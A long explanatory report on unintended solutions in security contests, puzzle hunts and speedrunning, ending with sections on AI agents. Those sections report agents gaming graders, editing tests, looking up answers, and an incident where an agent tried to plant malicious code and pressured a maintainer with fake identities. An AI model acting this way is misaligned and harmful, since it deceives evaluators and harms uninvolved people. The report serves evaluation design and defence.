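The contractor wanted teams to report every flaw. Apogee Research, the company that ran the rounds, objected that judges would then have to decide whether two attacks used different flaws or the same one. That is a real difficulty. In Suspicion, the attack using negative counts exploited the guard that the designers had weakened, but in another way. The contractor replied that STAC existed to produce good tools, and that a few doubtful scores would hardly have changed the ranking. The contractor's proposal was clearly better for measuring foresight.

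### What helped

At Apogee's request, the designers wrote down every guard on user input and its location in the code. They found this more helpful than anything else they tried, because they noticed several missing guards as they wrote. They also recommend reviewing earlier unplanned flaws, which can expose assumptions nobody knew they were making, such as that a number will be positive.

Automatic testing helped less. The contractor wrote some simple fuzzers, which try large numbers of varied inputs on a program, and ran them every night. The fuzzers found a few unplanned flaws but missed many others. The contractor also tried some of the teams' own tools but couldn't get usable results from them. In hindsight, it thought the best measure would have been to have its own full-time team attack the programs before release.

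At first, a program might appear in many versions, and one unplanned flaw could spoil the questions about all of them. From the fifth round on, each round had at most two versions of each program, which limited the damage. Spreading the versions over several rounds also gave the designers time for repairs.

By the end, teams found no unplanned flaws in some programs. They found several in BattleBoats in the fifth round but none in the sixth. In the last round, they found none in either version of CyberWallet or Roulette, and none in one of the two versions of each of LitMedia and Suspicion. CyberPoint International notes that the BattleBoats result may mean only that there were no flaws the teams could detect.

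That caution is sensible because CyberWallet and Roulette appeared only in the last round, when most teams had one week to work alone before the joint session. That round also had many more questions than before, and the contractor noticed that the collaborating teams were less thorough. But the research teams' tools had become much more accurate since the first round, so weaker searching alone doesn't explain the cleaner programs. The designers probably improved, but these results can't show by how much.

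### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

In DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, the searchers were autonomous systems that combined language models with conventional tools such as fuzzers. The organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source software, and the systems had to find and patch them. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems in the final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 22 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (DARPA, 2024).

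The finalists also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports 25, in ten software projects. The later count may include flaws not yet confirmed in August 2025. Every team found at least one. In the semifinal, the teams had found only one such flaw, in the database software SQLite3.

The 25 unplanned flaws in this contest are evidence about different designers than those in STAC. STAC's organisers had written the whole program, so an unplanned flaw was their own oversight. In this contest, the organisers had added flaws to other people's software, and the unplanned ones were mostly or entirely oversights by the original developers. The organisers counted on there being some. Eight of the 48 scored challenges contained no planted flaw and served only as places to look for real ones.

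Some of the 63 planted flaws were easy to find. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on them under ideal conditions, and it found 34. The organisers had made some flaws easy in order to test patching. By DARPA's count, the AI systems found 54, including 22 that the fuzzer couldn't find, often because the input had to follow a complicated format or pass a check that random changes would almost never satisfy. The AI systems therefore missed only two of the fuzzer's 34, and seven that it had also missed.

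Some of the misses had specific causes. Two flaws in the file-transfer program curl required exact encryption or similar calculations, which the language models kept getting wrong. Six flaws in the document software PDFBox were reached through the same entry point, and one of them made the program hang so often that the systems couldn't reach the others. An easy flaw had also hidden harder ones in STAC, but there the scoring stopped teams from looking further.

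The finalists that came second and third stopped working partway through, and another produced more than 1,200 attacks on a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. The 86% is therefore a low estimate of what the finalists could have found if they had all kept running.

It was harder to judge whether a flaw had been fixed than whether it had been found. Zhang and colleagues also gave two simpler AI agents the flaws and inputs that triggered them. People checked the patches that passed every automatic test and found that 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were wrong. Some blocked only the path that had caused the crash and left the underlying mistake in place, much as the contractor had done with the auction names in PowerBroker.

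### Ordinary capture-the-flag contests

Most CTF challenges also contain a planted flaw, but no judge reviews the solutions, so the organisers don't usually learn how each team solved a challenge.

Contests can detect some kinds of shortcut. In PicoCTF 2014, Burket and colleagues gave different teams versions of a challenge with different flags, so a team that submitted another version's flag had almost certainly copied it. About 0.8% of the flags submitted for these challenges were copies, and 14% of teams submitted at least one. In 68% of the cases, the team later solved the challenge itself. Submitted flags don't reveal unintended solutions, so counting those would require comparing the author's solution to each challenge with contestants' own accounts.

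Organisers' guides describe recurring shortcuts, though they don't say how common these are. rCTF warns about programs that compare a guess with the flag one character at a time and stop at the first mismatch. A contestant can recover the flag by timing the program, without understanding anything else, much as the error message allowed in the Code Blue contest. Another recurring mistake is to base a challenge on factoring a 512-bit number, which free software can factor. In both cases the author considered the intended method but overlooked a general-purpose tool.

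Corrected "revenge" versions of challenges are useful for testing how well authors fix their designs, because the same author, now aware of one unintended solution, faces the same contestants again. The share of revenge versions that also had an unintended solution would be a good measure of how much authors learn from a single failure.

Organisers can lock a revenge version's source files using the old flag as the password. rCTF warns against using the older form of zip encryption for this, because contestants can open such files without the password.

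Test-solving catches some problems before release. rCTF advises organisers to have colleagues play each challenge, stop accepting major changes shortly before the event, and run a full rehearsal on the real servers. It also recommends that they attack their own challenges with programs that try to use up memory, disk space or connections. For on-site events, it recommends running the solutions over the venue's network, which may block traffic that worked at home.

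But testing only a few versions of a challenge can easily miss a rare fault. In one PicoCTF challenge, the answer-checking mistake cut off any final "t" or "d", so it affected only about one version in 13. Burket and colleagues had solved several versions of each challenge beforehand without noticing it. If they solved five versions of this one, their chance of missing the mistake was (12/13)^5, or about 67%.

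### Attacks on the scoreboard

Contestants sometimes skip the challenges and attack the contest itself. Coldwind, who has played in CTFs for nearly 20 years, collected stories of this in a blog post, without naming the contests. Some of the stories are second-hand, and Coldwind warns that memory may have mixed up details.

In the simplest stories, teams broke into the scoreboard's database and changed their score. Years ago, organisers often considered this within the spirit of the event. They removed the false points but gave the team a bonus for finding the weakness.

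One scoreboard had a subtler flaw in its timing. It checked whether a team had already submitted a flag, awarded the points, and only then recorded the submission. A team that sent the same flag over several connections at once could pass the check several times and collect the points each time. This order would have been harmless if only one request could arrive at a time. Some *Super Mario 64* glitches also happen because the game checks a condition and acts on the result too late.

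Some contests let teams buy hints with points, so players registered a second team, bought hints with its points and used them for the first. Some organisers hid unreleased challenges at guessable web addresses, such as the next number in a series, which gave teams that guessed them a head start. Coldwind recommends scrapping rules that can't be enforced, such as limits on team size, since organisers can't reliably detect extra players.

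One of the post's readers suggested adding a challenge with no solution. If a team submits the flag for that challenge, the organisers know that someone has broken into their systems. The check works even if they didn't foresee the method, so it complements guards against particular attacks well.

AI help is likely to be as hard to police as extra teammates. A contestant can privately give a challenge to an AI system and submit the flag it finds. The finalists in DARPA's challenge spent about $152 per task, so price is not much of an obstacle. In contests where a challenge loses value as more teams solve it, a challenge that is easy for AI will also earn fewer points for the teams that solved it unaided.

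Old results also become less reassuring as searchers get stronger. Every STAC team missed 12 of the planted flaws, but the teams had only the tools and expertise of 2015 to 2019. The programs are public, so researchers could give them to current AI systems to see how many of those 12 flaws the systems find and how many unplanned flaws remain. The main complication is that the systems may have been trained on the contractor's solutions, which are also public.

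## Backsolving in puzzle hunts

Puzzle-hunt writers expect backsolving, unlike a glitch or an unintended solution, and many of them welcome it. They usually build a metapuzzle so that a team can solve it with 60–80% of its answers, since otherwise one very hard feeder could stop the team. But writers can still misjudge how much teams will backsolve, which puzzles they will skip, and how much sooner the hunt will end.

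### From 100,000 words to six

Suppose a round has eight feeders. Its metapuzzle shows a row of blanks for each answer, with one blank in each row circled. A team has solved every feeder except the fourth. The team's seven answers are all musical instruments, and the circled letters read OVE_TURE. The team submits OVERTURE and solves the metapuzzle.

The fourth row has seven blanks, with the third one circled, so the missing answer is a seven-letter instrument whose third letter is R. If the team starts with a list of 100,000 words, the length might cut it to 15,000 and the R to 1,000. Perhaps six of those are instruments: BARYTON, CORNETT, MARACAS, MARIMBA, SARANGI and SERPENT. The theme narrows the list the most, removing more than 99% of the words that fit the length and the letter.

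With unlimited guesses and no reason to prefer any of the six, the team needs 3.5 guesses on average and never has to look at the feeder. Hunts usually set a limit, though. Alex Irpan, who has taken part in more than ten Mystery Hunts and helped write two, reports in *MIT Mystery Hunt 2021* (2021) that teams that year could make three guesses every five minutes across a whole round. This is how such a limit would affect the invented team:

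| What the team knows | Words left | Chance that three guesses are enough | Longest wait at three guesses per five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 15,000 | 0.02% | 17 days |
| Length and one letter | 1,000 | 0.3% | 28 hours |
| Length, one letter and theme | 6 | 50% | 5 minutes |

The limit makes blind guessing hopeless but delays a team with good constraints by only five minutes. A limit of three guesses in total would be much stricter. The team would have an even chance if it picked among its candidates at random, and a somewhat better one in practice, because it would try MARIMBA before BARYTON.

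Real metapuzzles sometimes leave too many candidate answers. Irpan (2022) describes one in which every answer had nine letters, none repeated. That rule and one other constraint reduced a Scrabble dictionary to 226 words. Two solvers spent half an hour searching the list for words that fit the puzzles their team had abandoned, and found none. Most of the answers had little to do with the subjects of their puzzles, which Irpan suspects was deliberate. The team easily backsolved the last two answers once it had the other seven.

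An unfinished feeder can supply the missing constraint. In 2020 Irpan's team noticed that the answers in one round were connected with horses from the Kentucky Derby. Some members were working on a feeder about the quiz show *The Weakest Link* and knew that its answer was two four-letter words. The horse Pink Star made someone think of PINK SLIP, a dismissal notice, which suited a show that dismisses its contestants. According to Irpan (2020), the guess was right and let the team solve the metapuzzle with five of its 12 answers. The team backsolved three of the other seven within an hour.

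### What the submission logs record

The organisers of the 2020 and 2022 hunts published every answer that teams submitted. The 2020 log, described in MIT Mystery Hunt's *Statistics*, shows when each puzzle opened for a team, which guesses were right or wrong, and which were delayed by the limit. MIT Mystery Hunt (2022) provides a similar log and some totals. Neither page counts backsolves, and the logs don't record how a team found an answer.

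A rough way to count backsolves is to compare when a team solved each feeder with when it solved the metapuzzle. If the feeder came later, the team may well have used the metapuzzle to get its answer. In Star Rats, a set of 13 feeders and a metapuzzle that the organisers released a month before the 2022 hunt, 186 teams solved at least one puzzle. Teams solved nine feeders on average before the metapuzzle. If every team had then solved the other four, about 31% of the feeder answers would have come after the metapuzzle. The real proportion was probably lower, because some teams must have stopped after the metapuzzle.

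This method counts some ordinary solves as backsolves, because solvers may be nearly finished with a feeder when their teammates solve the metapuzzle, or may go back to it later for fun. Teams can also get an answer from a hint or by spending a "free answer", a token from the organisers.

The method misses other backsolves. Irpan's team guessed PINK SLIP before solving the metapuzzle, so the method would count this as an ordinary solve. In one part of the 2022 hunt, backsolves gave the team all 25 answers before the main metapuzzle opened.

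Some rounds don't fit the method. In the 2020 hunt's Safari Adventure round, a puzzle could have several answers that went to different metapuzzles. A round in 2021 gave teams the metapuzzle's answer at the start, so the method would count every feeder solved there as a backsolve. A better estimate would come from looking for bursts of correct answers in the minutes after a team solves a metapuzzle, then checking a sample against the teams' own spreadsheets.

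Irpan classified backsolves by hand for a smaller hunt, *Puzzles are Magic*, by reading its log for guesses that looked like them. Teams made 4.38 guesses per ordinary solve and 5.36 per backsolve, about 22% more. Irpan concluded that wild guesses come from both kinds of solving. Teams in that hunt could guess almost without limit and learned when they were partly right, so both averages would probably be lower in a Mystery Hunt. They also don't measure what share of the answers teams backsolved.

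Guessing freely may not help much. In the 2020 Mystery Hunt, teams with a lower proportion of correct guesses tended to solve more puzzles, but the trend disappeared when Irpan removed teams with fewer than ten solves. Many of the removed teams had solved a few puzzles without a wrong guess.

### How backsolving spreads

Most of the detailed accounts in this section come from Irpan, who usually plays for a strong team called teammate. Irpan says the team guesses far more than most, so these accounts describe determined searchers rather than typical teams.

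Skipping feeders saves a disproportionate amount of time because teams tend to skip the hardest ones. Irpan estimates that solving a metapuzzle with 60% of its feeders solved saves a team 50–60% of the time the full round would have taken. If each backsolve also unlocks a new puzzle, the team gets the same reward as for an ordinary solve, often for a few minutes' work.

Backsolving became excessive in the 2017 hunt. In Irpan's account, the text accompanying the metapuzzles contained so many hints that teams solved the metapuzzles early. The solutions gave teams constraints for backsolving, and the backsolved answers raised the levels of the hunt's characters, which was the main way to unlock puzzles. At one point Irpan's team had three rounds open with no solves in them because it was moving so fast elsewhere. It backsolved the puzzles for one character, the Cleric, so aggressively that the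 organisers stopped confirming those answers for an hour.

The team finished fourth, around midday on Saturday, with nine puzzles unsolved. The hunt was shorter than its writers had expected. They knew about backsolving and had written both the hints and the unlock rules, but they underestimated how strongly the hints and rules would reinforce each other. Their mistake was similar to a game designer overlooking a route.

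Which puzzles teams backsolve also depends on which ones they leave until last. Before the 2022 hunt, several groups of two to four people from the team teammate worked on Star Rats separately. Irpan thought every group had backsolved the same puzzle, *The Rescuers*, because they all tended to start with the same kinds of puzzle. The groups came from one team, so other teams may well have skipped something else. Still, if a puzzle's format puts people off, its writer can expect many of them never to solve it properly.

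In 2025 the same team backsolved whole metapuzzles. One of that year's rounds contained eight metapuzzles called shell corporations, and some of their answers were inputs to other shells. The team was stuck until someone asked whether shell corporations should contain other shell corporations (Irpan, 2025). Solvers then shouted across the room to compare what each shell needed. They backsolved the seventh shell, worked through it properly, and used what they learned on the fourth. Later they backsolved the fifth and sixth. They had already solved the third without any of its feeders, by using a computer to try keys for a simple cipher.

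The team backsolved five metapuzzles during the hunt, and Irpan considered this one of the most exciting things a solver can do. The writers had linked the shells on purpose, so they presumably expected some backsolving.

The 2021 hunt went further and made backsolving compulsory. In one round, teams received the metapuzzle's answer, GALAXY, and had to work out how the feeders produced it. One feeder, *Twins*, could not be solved on its own. Irpan's team inferred from an uncertain theory that the answer to *Twins* began with G and had E as its fifth letter, and someone guessed GLOBE. GLOBE then became the given metapuzzle answer for the next level. The team took 12 hours to finish the first level, and other teams took longer.

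Backsolving can also succeed by luck. Irpan (2026) recalls a metapuzzle that listed 26 numbers, which the team took to be positions in a long string of letters but which were lengths. The team still used the mistaken theory to get the correct answer to a missing feeder, and that answer helped them discover what the numbers meant. A log would record this the same way as a well-reasoned backsolve.

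Solvers miss part of the hunt when they backsolve. In 2025 the team called teammate wondered why it was missing from a montage of team photographs at the closing ceremony, then realised that it had backsolved the puzzle that asked for the photograph. Backsolving can also spoil the fun for other members of the team. In 2020 someone backsolved a puzzle that others had worked on for hours and were minutes from finishing.

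### A hunt that was too hard

Writers can also make a hunt much too long. According to Puzzles Wiki's *MIT Mystery Hunt 2023*, that hunt started at 1 p.m. on Friday and the winning team finished at 7:23 a.m. on Monday, more than 66 hours later. By comparison, the winners of the 2026 hunt took around 50 hours to solve about 230 puzzles, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026).

Irpan helped write the 2023 hunt and blamed "a systematic underestimation of difficulty and length" in *A Prelude to the Inevitable Long Post About MIT Mystery Hunt 2023* (2023). The team had planned to start with fairly easy puzzles, move on to medium ones, and save the hardest for the last rounds. The first set turned out medium, the second medium to hard, and the last harder than intended. During the hunt, the organisers cut part of one round and gave out many free answers.

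The 2023 MIT Mystery Hunt team had tested its puzzles extensively. *Writing MIT Mystery Hunt 2023* (Irpan, 2023) counts 338 puzzle ideas and almost 500 test-solving sessions. In general, each puzzle needed two clean tests, and testers rated it from 1 to 6 for fun and for difficulty. Evan Chen, who also worked on the 2021 hunt, thought the process was basically the same for both hunts. In *Mystery Hunt 2023* (Chen, 2023), Chen considers most of the individual puzzles defensible but the average difficulty too high.

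Suppose a hunt has 150 puzzles of equal planned length, and the writers typically misjudge each one by 50% in either direction. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the total is typically off by about 4% (50% divided by the square root of 150). But if every puzzle takes a third longer than planned, the errors don't cancel, and a hunt meant to last 50 hours lasts 67. Each puzzle's editor would see only a small overrun, such as four hours instead of three, and have no reason to worry.

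The order of the puzzles made matters worse in 2023. The opening section had five rounds, and for a long time the writers hadn't decided which would come first. All five were about equally difficult, so none made an easy start. Chen was horrified to learn, only on the first morning of the hunt, that one of Chen's puzzles was in the opening round. Nobody could have noticed the problem by testing that puzzle alone.

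Testing a feeder on its own also can't show whether teams will bother to solve it. The testers have no metapuzzle to work backwards from, so they have to solve the feeder directly. If half the teams skip that puzzle, the testers' times will overestimate how long teams spend on it, and designers won't be able to foresee a cascade like the one in 2017 from those times. Testing puzzles one at a time doesn't show how tired people will be by Sunday or how many of them can work in parallel, either.

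Testers themselves sometimes dismiss signs that a puzzle is too long. Irpan, a new writer for the 2013 hunt, spent nine hours testing a single puzzle and reported that it seemed long, but assumed that a real programmer would be much faster. That hunt also ran into Monday.

### Testing more than one puzzle

Writers can use old puzzles to gauge how hard new ones are. When the writers of the 2021 hunt tested one large round, five of its puzzles weren't ready, so they substituted five from a 2015 round of known difficulty. According to Irpan's *A Boötes Shaped Addendum to Writing Mystery Hunt 2023* (2023), the solving times showed that the new puzzles were only a little harder than the old ones. This method addresses a shared error because it doesn't require the testers' ratings to be accurate. Irpan doubted that the writers could have changed much if the test had gone badly, since they had already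 written about 90% of the round.

Testing a whole round can also expose problems with its rules. *Writing MIT Mystery Hunt 2026* (2026) describes a round in which teams drew clues from a pool. In an early design, they earned clues by playing a game that advanced slowly over time. Testing a prototype led the writers to replace the game with small puzzles called quests. One writer called the game an artificial wall because it made teams wait however well they were solving.

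A full test of the hunt needs many people who haven't already seen the puzzles. The writers of the 2024 hunt tried one in December 2023, with most of the puzzles in place. In */dev/joe's Experience Constructing MIT Mystery Hunt 2024* (2024), one of them explains that too many testers dropped out. A few veterans then read the remaining puzzles and their solutions and picked some to test again. The writers spent their last two weeks replacing several puzzles that were too long or had other problems.

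The 2024 hunt still ran long, with no winner by 10 p.m. on Sunday. Irpan (2024) attributes this mainly to its 237 puzzles, which also tended to be harder than the structure allowed. The number of puzzles alone didn't make a long hunt inevitable. In 2022 the fastest team solved the first 40 or so in five and a half hours, and at that pace 237 would take about 33 hours. The incomplete test may have prevented a worse outcome, but we can't tell from one hunt how much it helped.

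Even a rehearsal can miss a problem that appears on the day. The 2024 organisers had tested their web server under a heavy load, and it had recovered after an initial delay, but it stopped responding when the hunt began. Irpan, who helped look for the fault, never learned why the test had missed it.

### Limiting the shortcuts

Guess limits work well against teams that would otherwise submit every possibility. After the 2021 limit took effect, the team teammate raised its informal threshold for guessing from 10% confidence to 30%. Each of the invented team's six instruments had a 17% chance of being right, so that team would have made its first guess under the old threshold but not under the new one. The limit sometimes delayed teammate, but never in an important way.

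Guess limits also penalise people who have done most of the work. In 2020 some solvers knew the three letters of an answer but not their order. They tried four of the six possible orders, then stopped for fear of locking out teammates working on other puzzles. The answer was one of the two they hadn't tried. The team later lost 40 minutes to two lockouts on a metapuzzle, and then appointed an "answer guess dictator" to approve every guess.

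By 2026, the wait grew longer after repeated mistakes, and organisers sometimes intervened. Irpan's team was sure of all but the last letter of one answer and asked the organisers to confirm it rather than risk a lockout of more than ten minutes. Organisers can use a stricter limit without spoiling the hunt for teams if someone is available to make exceptions.

Writers could instead design metapuzzles that reveal less about missing answers. The one that left 226 candidates shows that this can work, as does one from 2025. A teammate expected an easy backsolve, but too many words fit, and the team had to solve the feeder.

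The same constraints also help people solve the puzzle as intended. In a crossword, each letter belongs to two words, so solvers can catch a mistake in one by checking the other. Irpan recommends this kind of redundancy because solvers always make errors, however clear the clues are, but it also lets them fill in answers without solving the clues. Irpan thinks the 2026 metapuzzle with the 26 numbers had too few checks. Solvers had several plausible ways to interpret each step, couldn't tell which was wrong, and needed a hint to finish. Removing constraints therefore risks replacing a hunt like 2017's with one like 2023's.

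The 2026 organisers separated the two in part of their hunt with milestone puzzles called capstones. These used information that teams collected from solved puzzles but didn't depend on the puzzles' answers, so solving a capstone didn't reveal a missing answer, and the writers could put the feeders in any order of difficulty. The main drawback was that Irpan's team paid less attention to capstones and was slow to realise that they controlled access to later rounds.

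Unlock rules have the most direct effect on how much teams backsolve. Puzzles Wiki recommends backsolving a feeder that belongs to only one metapuzzle if solving the feeder still helps to unlock new puzzles, because the team then gets a reward even after finishing the metapuzzle. Organisers who want less backsolving could reduce that reward, but stuck teams would lose a way to keep going and would need more hints or free answers.

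Free answers can lead to a series of backsolves. In 2022 the team called teammate used two on a round because it expected to backsolve the rest easily, and Irpan thinks this helped it win. In 2023 teams saved their free answers and used them to clear whole rounds at the end. The 2024 organisers therefore required teams to use some immediately, which Irpan thought worked better.

The 2025 hunt let teams choose which puzzles to unlock. When everyone gets puzzles in the same order, teams are most likely to skip the last few in a round, and the writers of those puzzles may see hardly anyone solve them. Giving teams a choice spreads the skipping more evenly. It also made more work for the organisers, and Irpan warned that the system had succeeded with more than 100 people helping to run the event.

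In 2024, a team called teammate gave up backsolving to avoid winning, because winners have to write the next hunt. It forbade its members to look at a metapuzzle until they had solved every feeder. Irpan found this rule more restrictive than it sounded. The team finished two metapuzzles short, but that hunt was unusually long, so it is hard to say how much the rule contributed.

### AI tools in 2025 and 2026

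Irpan's account of the 2025 hunt describes plenty of computer help, but from ordinary programs. A four-year-old script filled in a grid of letters in 25 seconds. Another program reduced 19,683 possible solutions to 38. Four people divided those up to check by hand, and the first person found the right one immediately.

Language models had a small but definite effect on Irpan's team in 2026. The solvers mostly turned to them after trying a web search. Google's Gemini 3 interpreted a chart that Irpan hadn't been able to understand, which led to progress on two related puzzles. Irpan didn't think the models had changed the team's finishing time much.

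After the hunt, people tried a few of its text-only puzzles on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. It solved one about factorisation in 41 minutes and took 16 minutes to solve another that had five letters already filled in. Irpan guessed this cost about $20. Both puzzles were close to mathematics or programming, where such models are strong, and Irpan doesn't say how many others the model failed to solve.

The team had got stuck on the factorisation puzzle and backsolved it, so an AI tool could have helped them solve it normally. If models can solve the feeders that people find hardest, teams will have less need to skip them. But a model could also check all 226 candidate words against an abandoned puzzle much faster than two tired solvers. Metapuzzles that rely on a large number of possible answers to prevent backsolving would then give less protection, whereas a limit on guesses applies equally to people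 and machines.

Irpan would prefer hunts to ban language models. Organisers would struggle to enforce a ban, because teams solve in their own rooms and many members take part from home. They could instead include AI tools in test-solving, which would at least show which puzzles a model can already solve.

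## AI agents as searchers: tests and incidents

Researchers have begun to give AI agents the kinds of tasks that speedrunners and CTF players take on. An agent here is a language model that works over many steps, reading the results of its actions before choosing the next ones. Some tests measure how well agents improve on a route. Others have shown, sometimes by accident, what agents do when they can't find the intended route.

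### Speedrunning by language models

*SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) tested more than ten models on ten games and counted the frames each needed to reach a goal. In "online" play, the agent looks at the screen and picks its next few button presses while the game runs. In "offline" play, the agent never sees the screen. It writes the inputs for a whole run, software replays them and reports when the run reached the goal, and the agent edits the inputs and tries again, usually for 200 turns. People make tool-assisted speedruns in much the same way. Offline agents start either from a slow but working run, called a seed, or from scratch.

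In online play of *Pokémon Blue*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached the first gym badge in 160,021 frames, or about 44 minutes. The human record is about 40,435 frames, or 11 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took seven times as long as the human and Grok 4.6 nearly 12 times, while Kimi K3 got stuck well before the badge. The human run used no glitches, so the gap reflects planning and execution rather than knowledge of glitches. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may already do better.

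In *SuperTux*, an open-source platform game, most agents produced faster runs without a seed than with one. Eleven agents started from the same 9,498-frame run of one level, and the best cut it to 8,412 frames. When the same agents had to write their own runs, eight finished the level, in 1,844 to 2,405 frames, and three never finished. Even the slowest of the eight was more than three times as fast as the best seeded run, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was about five times as fast from scratch as with the seed.

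Fujinuma and colleagues think the seeded agents searched only near the route they were given. One wrong input can ruin everything after it, which makes large changes to a working run risky. So when agents beat the intended route only slightly, a designer can't rule out a much faster one. The comparison covers only one level, though, and the researchers had just one run from scratch on a second game.

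Extra attempts also helped. In most of the experiments, an agent could test one version of its run per turn. When the researchers allowed up to 200 tests per turn, GLM 5.2 came close to the human record on the first level of *Super Mario Land*. They conclude that the number of trials mattered more than the choice of model. This agrees with the simple search formula, in which extra attempts can make up for a weaker searcher. But the evidence is limited because it comes from three models on one level and one model on another.

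Improving an excellent run was much harder. GPT-5.6 Sol spent 200 turns on a 2003 tool-assisted run of *Super Mario Bros.* and saved three of its 18,834 frames, or a twentieth of a second. People had already replaced that run with faster ones. In another experiment, an agent merged two very good runs into one that was 26 frames shorter than the faster of the two.

Agents also did better on famous games. The researchers compared *Pokémon* with *Tuxemon*, a similar open-source game that probably appears much less in the models' training data. The largest improvement on a seed was 24.4% in *Pokémon* and 5.9% in *Tuxemon*, where four of the 11 agents never reached the first gym. Kimi K3 improved most in *Pokémon* but not at all in *Tuxemon*. A difference in difficulty alone wouldn't explain that change in ranking, so some of the agents' apparent skill may be memory of what people have written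 about *Pokémon*.

The gains that Fujinuma and colleagues explain came from removing lost battles and deaths, not from glitches. They mention the code-execution discovery in *Super Mario Bros.* as an example of what speedrunning can demand, but report nothing similar from their agents.

### Why game-playing programs miss glitches

Cook and colleagues argue that ordinary game-playing programs miss the glitches speedrunners use partly because researchers usually give a program a list of actions to choose from, and often include only sensible moves. Speedrunners of *Resident Evil 7*, by contrast, open the settings menu several times during a run to change the frame rate limit. Cook and colleagues know of no game-playing agent that has had access to a game's settings.

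Timing is another restriction. *Super Mario Bros.* runs at about 60 frames per second, but programs in a Mario-playing competition could make only 25 decisions per second, which is too slow for tricks that depend on a single frame.

Researchers may also test programs on their own version of a game. A defect makes the original *Pac-Man* break down on a late level, called the "kill screen", but programs in *Pac-Man* competitions could never reach it because they played a researcher's version. Some programs simplify the game further. The best solvers for *Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing boxes, ignore the player character and consider only the boxes.

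Finding a glitch is also different from finding a use for it. In their first project, Cook and colleagues tried only to get an agent to perform a trick that *Celeste Classic* players already knew.

SpeedrunBench's offline setting removes the timing restriction by letting the agent control every frame. But the agent can still use only the controller, and it learns little about what happened on the way to the goal. When a human player crashed *The Lost Levels* in 2025, the crash became a route because someone could see it and examine the code. An agent that caused the same crash would learn only that the run had failed.

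Tests of programming and security skills lift most of these restrictions. The designer gives the agent a computer on which it can write and run its own programs, and sometimes an internet connection, rather than a short list of legal moves.

### Shortcuts in evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched the logs of its past tests for solutions the designers hadn't intended. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) divides these solutions into two categories. In "solution contamination", the agent finds information that improperly gives away the answer. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task.

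They call both "cheating", but an agent can cheat without breaking a stated rule. NIST explains that cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. The term therefore means much the same as "unplanned route".

| Benchmark | Intended task | Shortcut that worked | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve a past CTF challenge | Finding the flag or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
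| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a past bug in real software | Reading a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a past bug in real software | Passing the tests without a real fix | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Attack a server through a particular flaw | Causing the required effect another way | 4.8% |

The percentages are lower bounds because CAISI's search may have missed cases. On Cybench's 40 tasks, CAISI found three cases for OpenAI's GPT-5, one for its predecessor o3, and none for the other nine models it checked for this shortcut. On 498 SWE-bench tasks, o3 looked up newer code twice, and OpenAI's o4-mini passed the tests without a proper fix five times.

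CVE-Bench had the highest rate, and several models found loopholes in the same few tasks. One task asked for a specially written request that would trap a server in an endless loop. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. GPT-4o was already an old model in 2025, so a designer didn't need a strong searcher to find this mistake.

CAISI also recorded shortcuts that failed, which glitch catalogues seldom do. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded. Some agents edited their own copy of a target program to make it easier to attack, which had no effect on the real target. Others changed the tests that would grade their work, but the scoring system restored the original tests before grading. These safeguards worked against agents that tried to get past them, although stronger agents might try something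 else.

Other evaluators have found higher rates. NIST reports that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, and that their scores fell by about 15% when it blocked the site. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that agents could not solve honestly. Some leading models cheated on most of these, and more capable models generally cheated more. CAISI's low rates come mainly from tasks with an intended solution, so they are weak evidence of how agents behave when they have no legitimate way to finish.

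CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* advises test designers to review agents' logs as well as their scores. People can't read every log, so CAISI had language models flag suspicious ones. It began with model reviewers that flagged too much, corrected them by hand, and combined the verdicts of several models. The reviewers became much more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution. Without it, an honest solution may look like a shortcut, because a CTF designer can hide a flag in so many ways. The organisers of DARPA's STAC contests also had the intended solutions.

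CAISI also found faults in its own instructions. It had never told agents not to look up Cybench flags. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden them to look up more information about a vulnerability, even though it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. It now recommends that designers state exactly which rules they mean to enforce, then discard or fail the runs that break them.

Some of CAISI's changes don't rely on the agent's cooperation. It now runs its programming tests offline and limits internet access in its security tests to installing software and visiting approved sites. It also suggests that designers publish the intended conditions for each benchmark. CAISI had been running SWE-bench with internet access while others ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading their transcripts.

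### Internet access by design

In CAISI's cases, the main damage was a misleading score. In July 2026, however, agents working on a CTF-style test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, acted against people who had nothing to do with the test. The agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a flag. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models and records 19 out-of-scope actions in ten of those runs.

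| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, but warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

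The agents could reach the internet without bypassing any security controls because the institute had given them access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do. It assumed that agents would not use the connection against real people. The institute had considered this risk acceptable with earlier models, and admits that it was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

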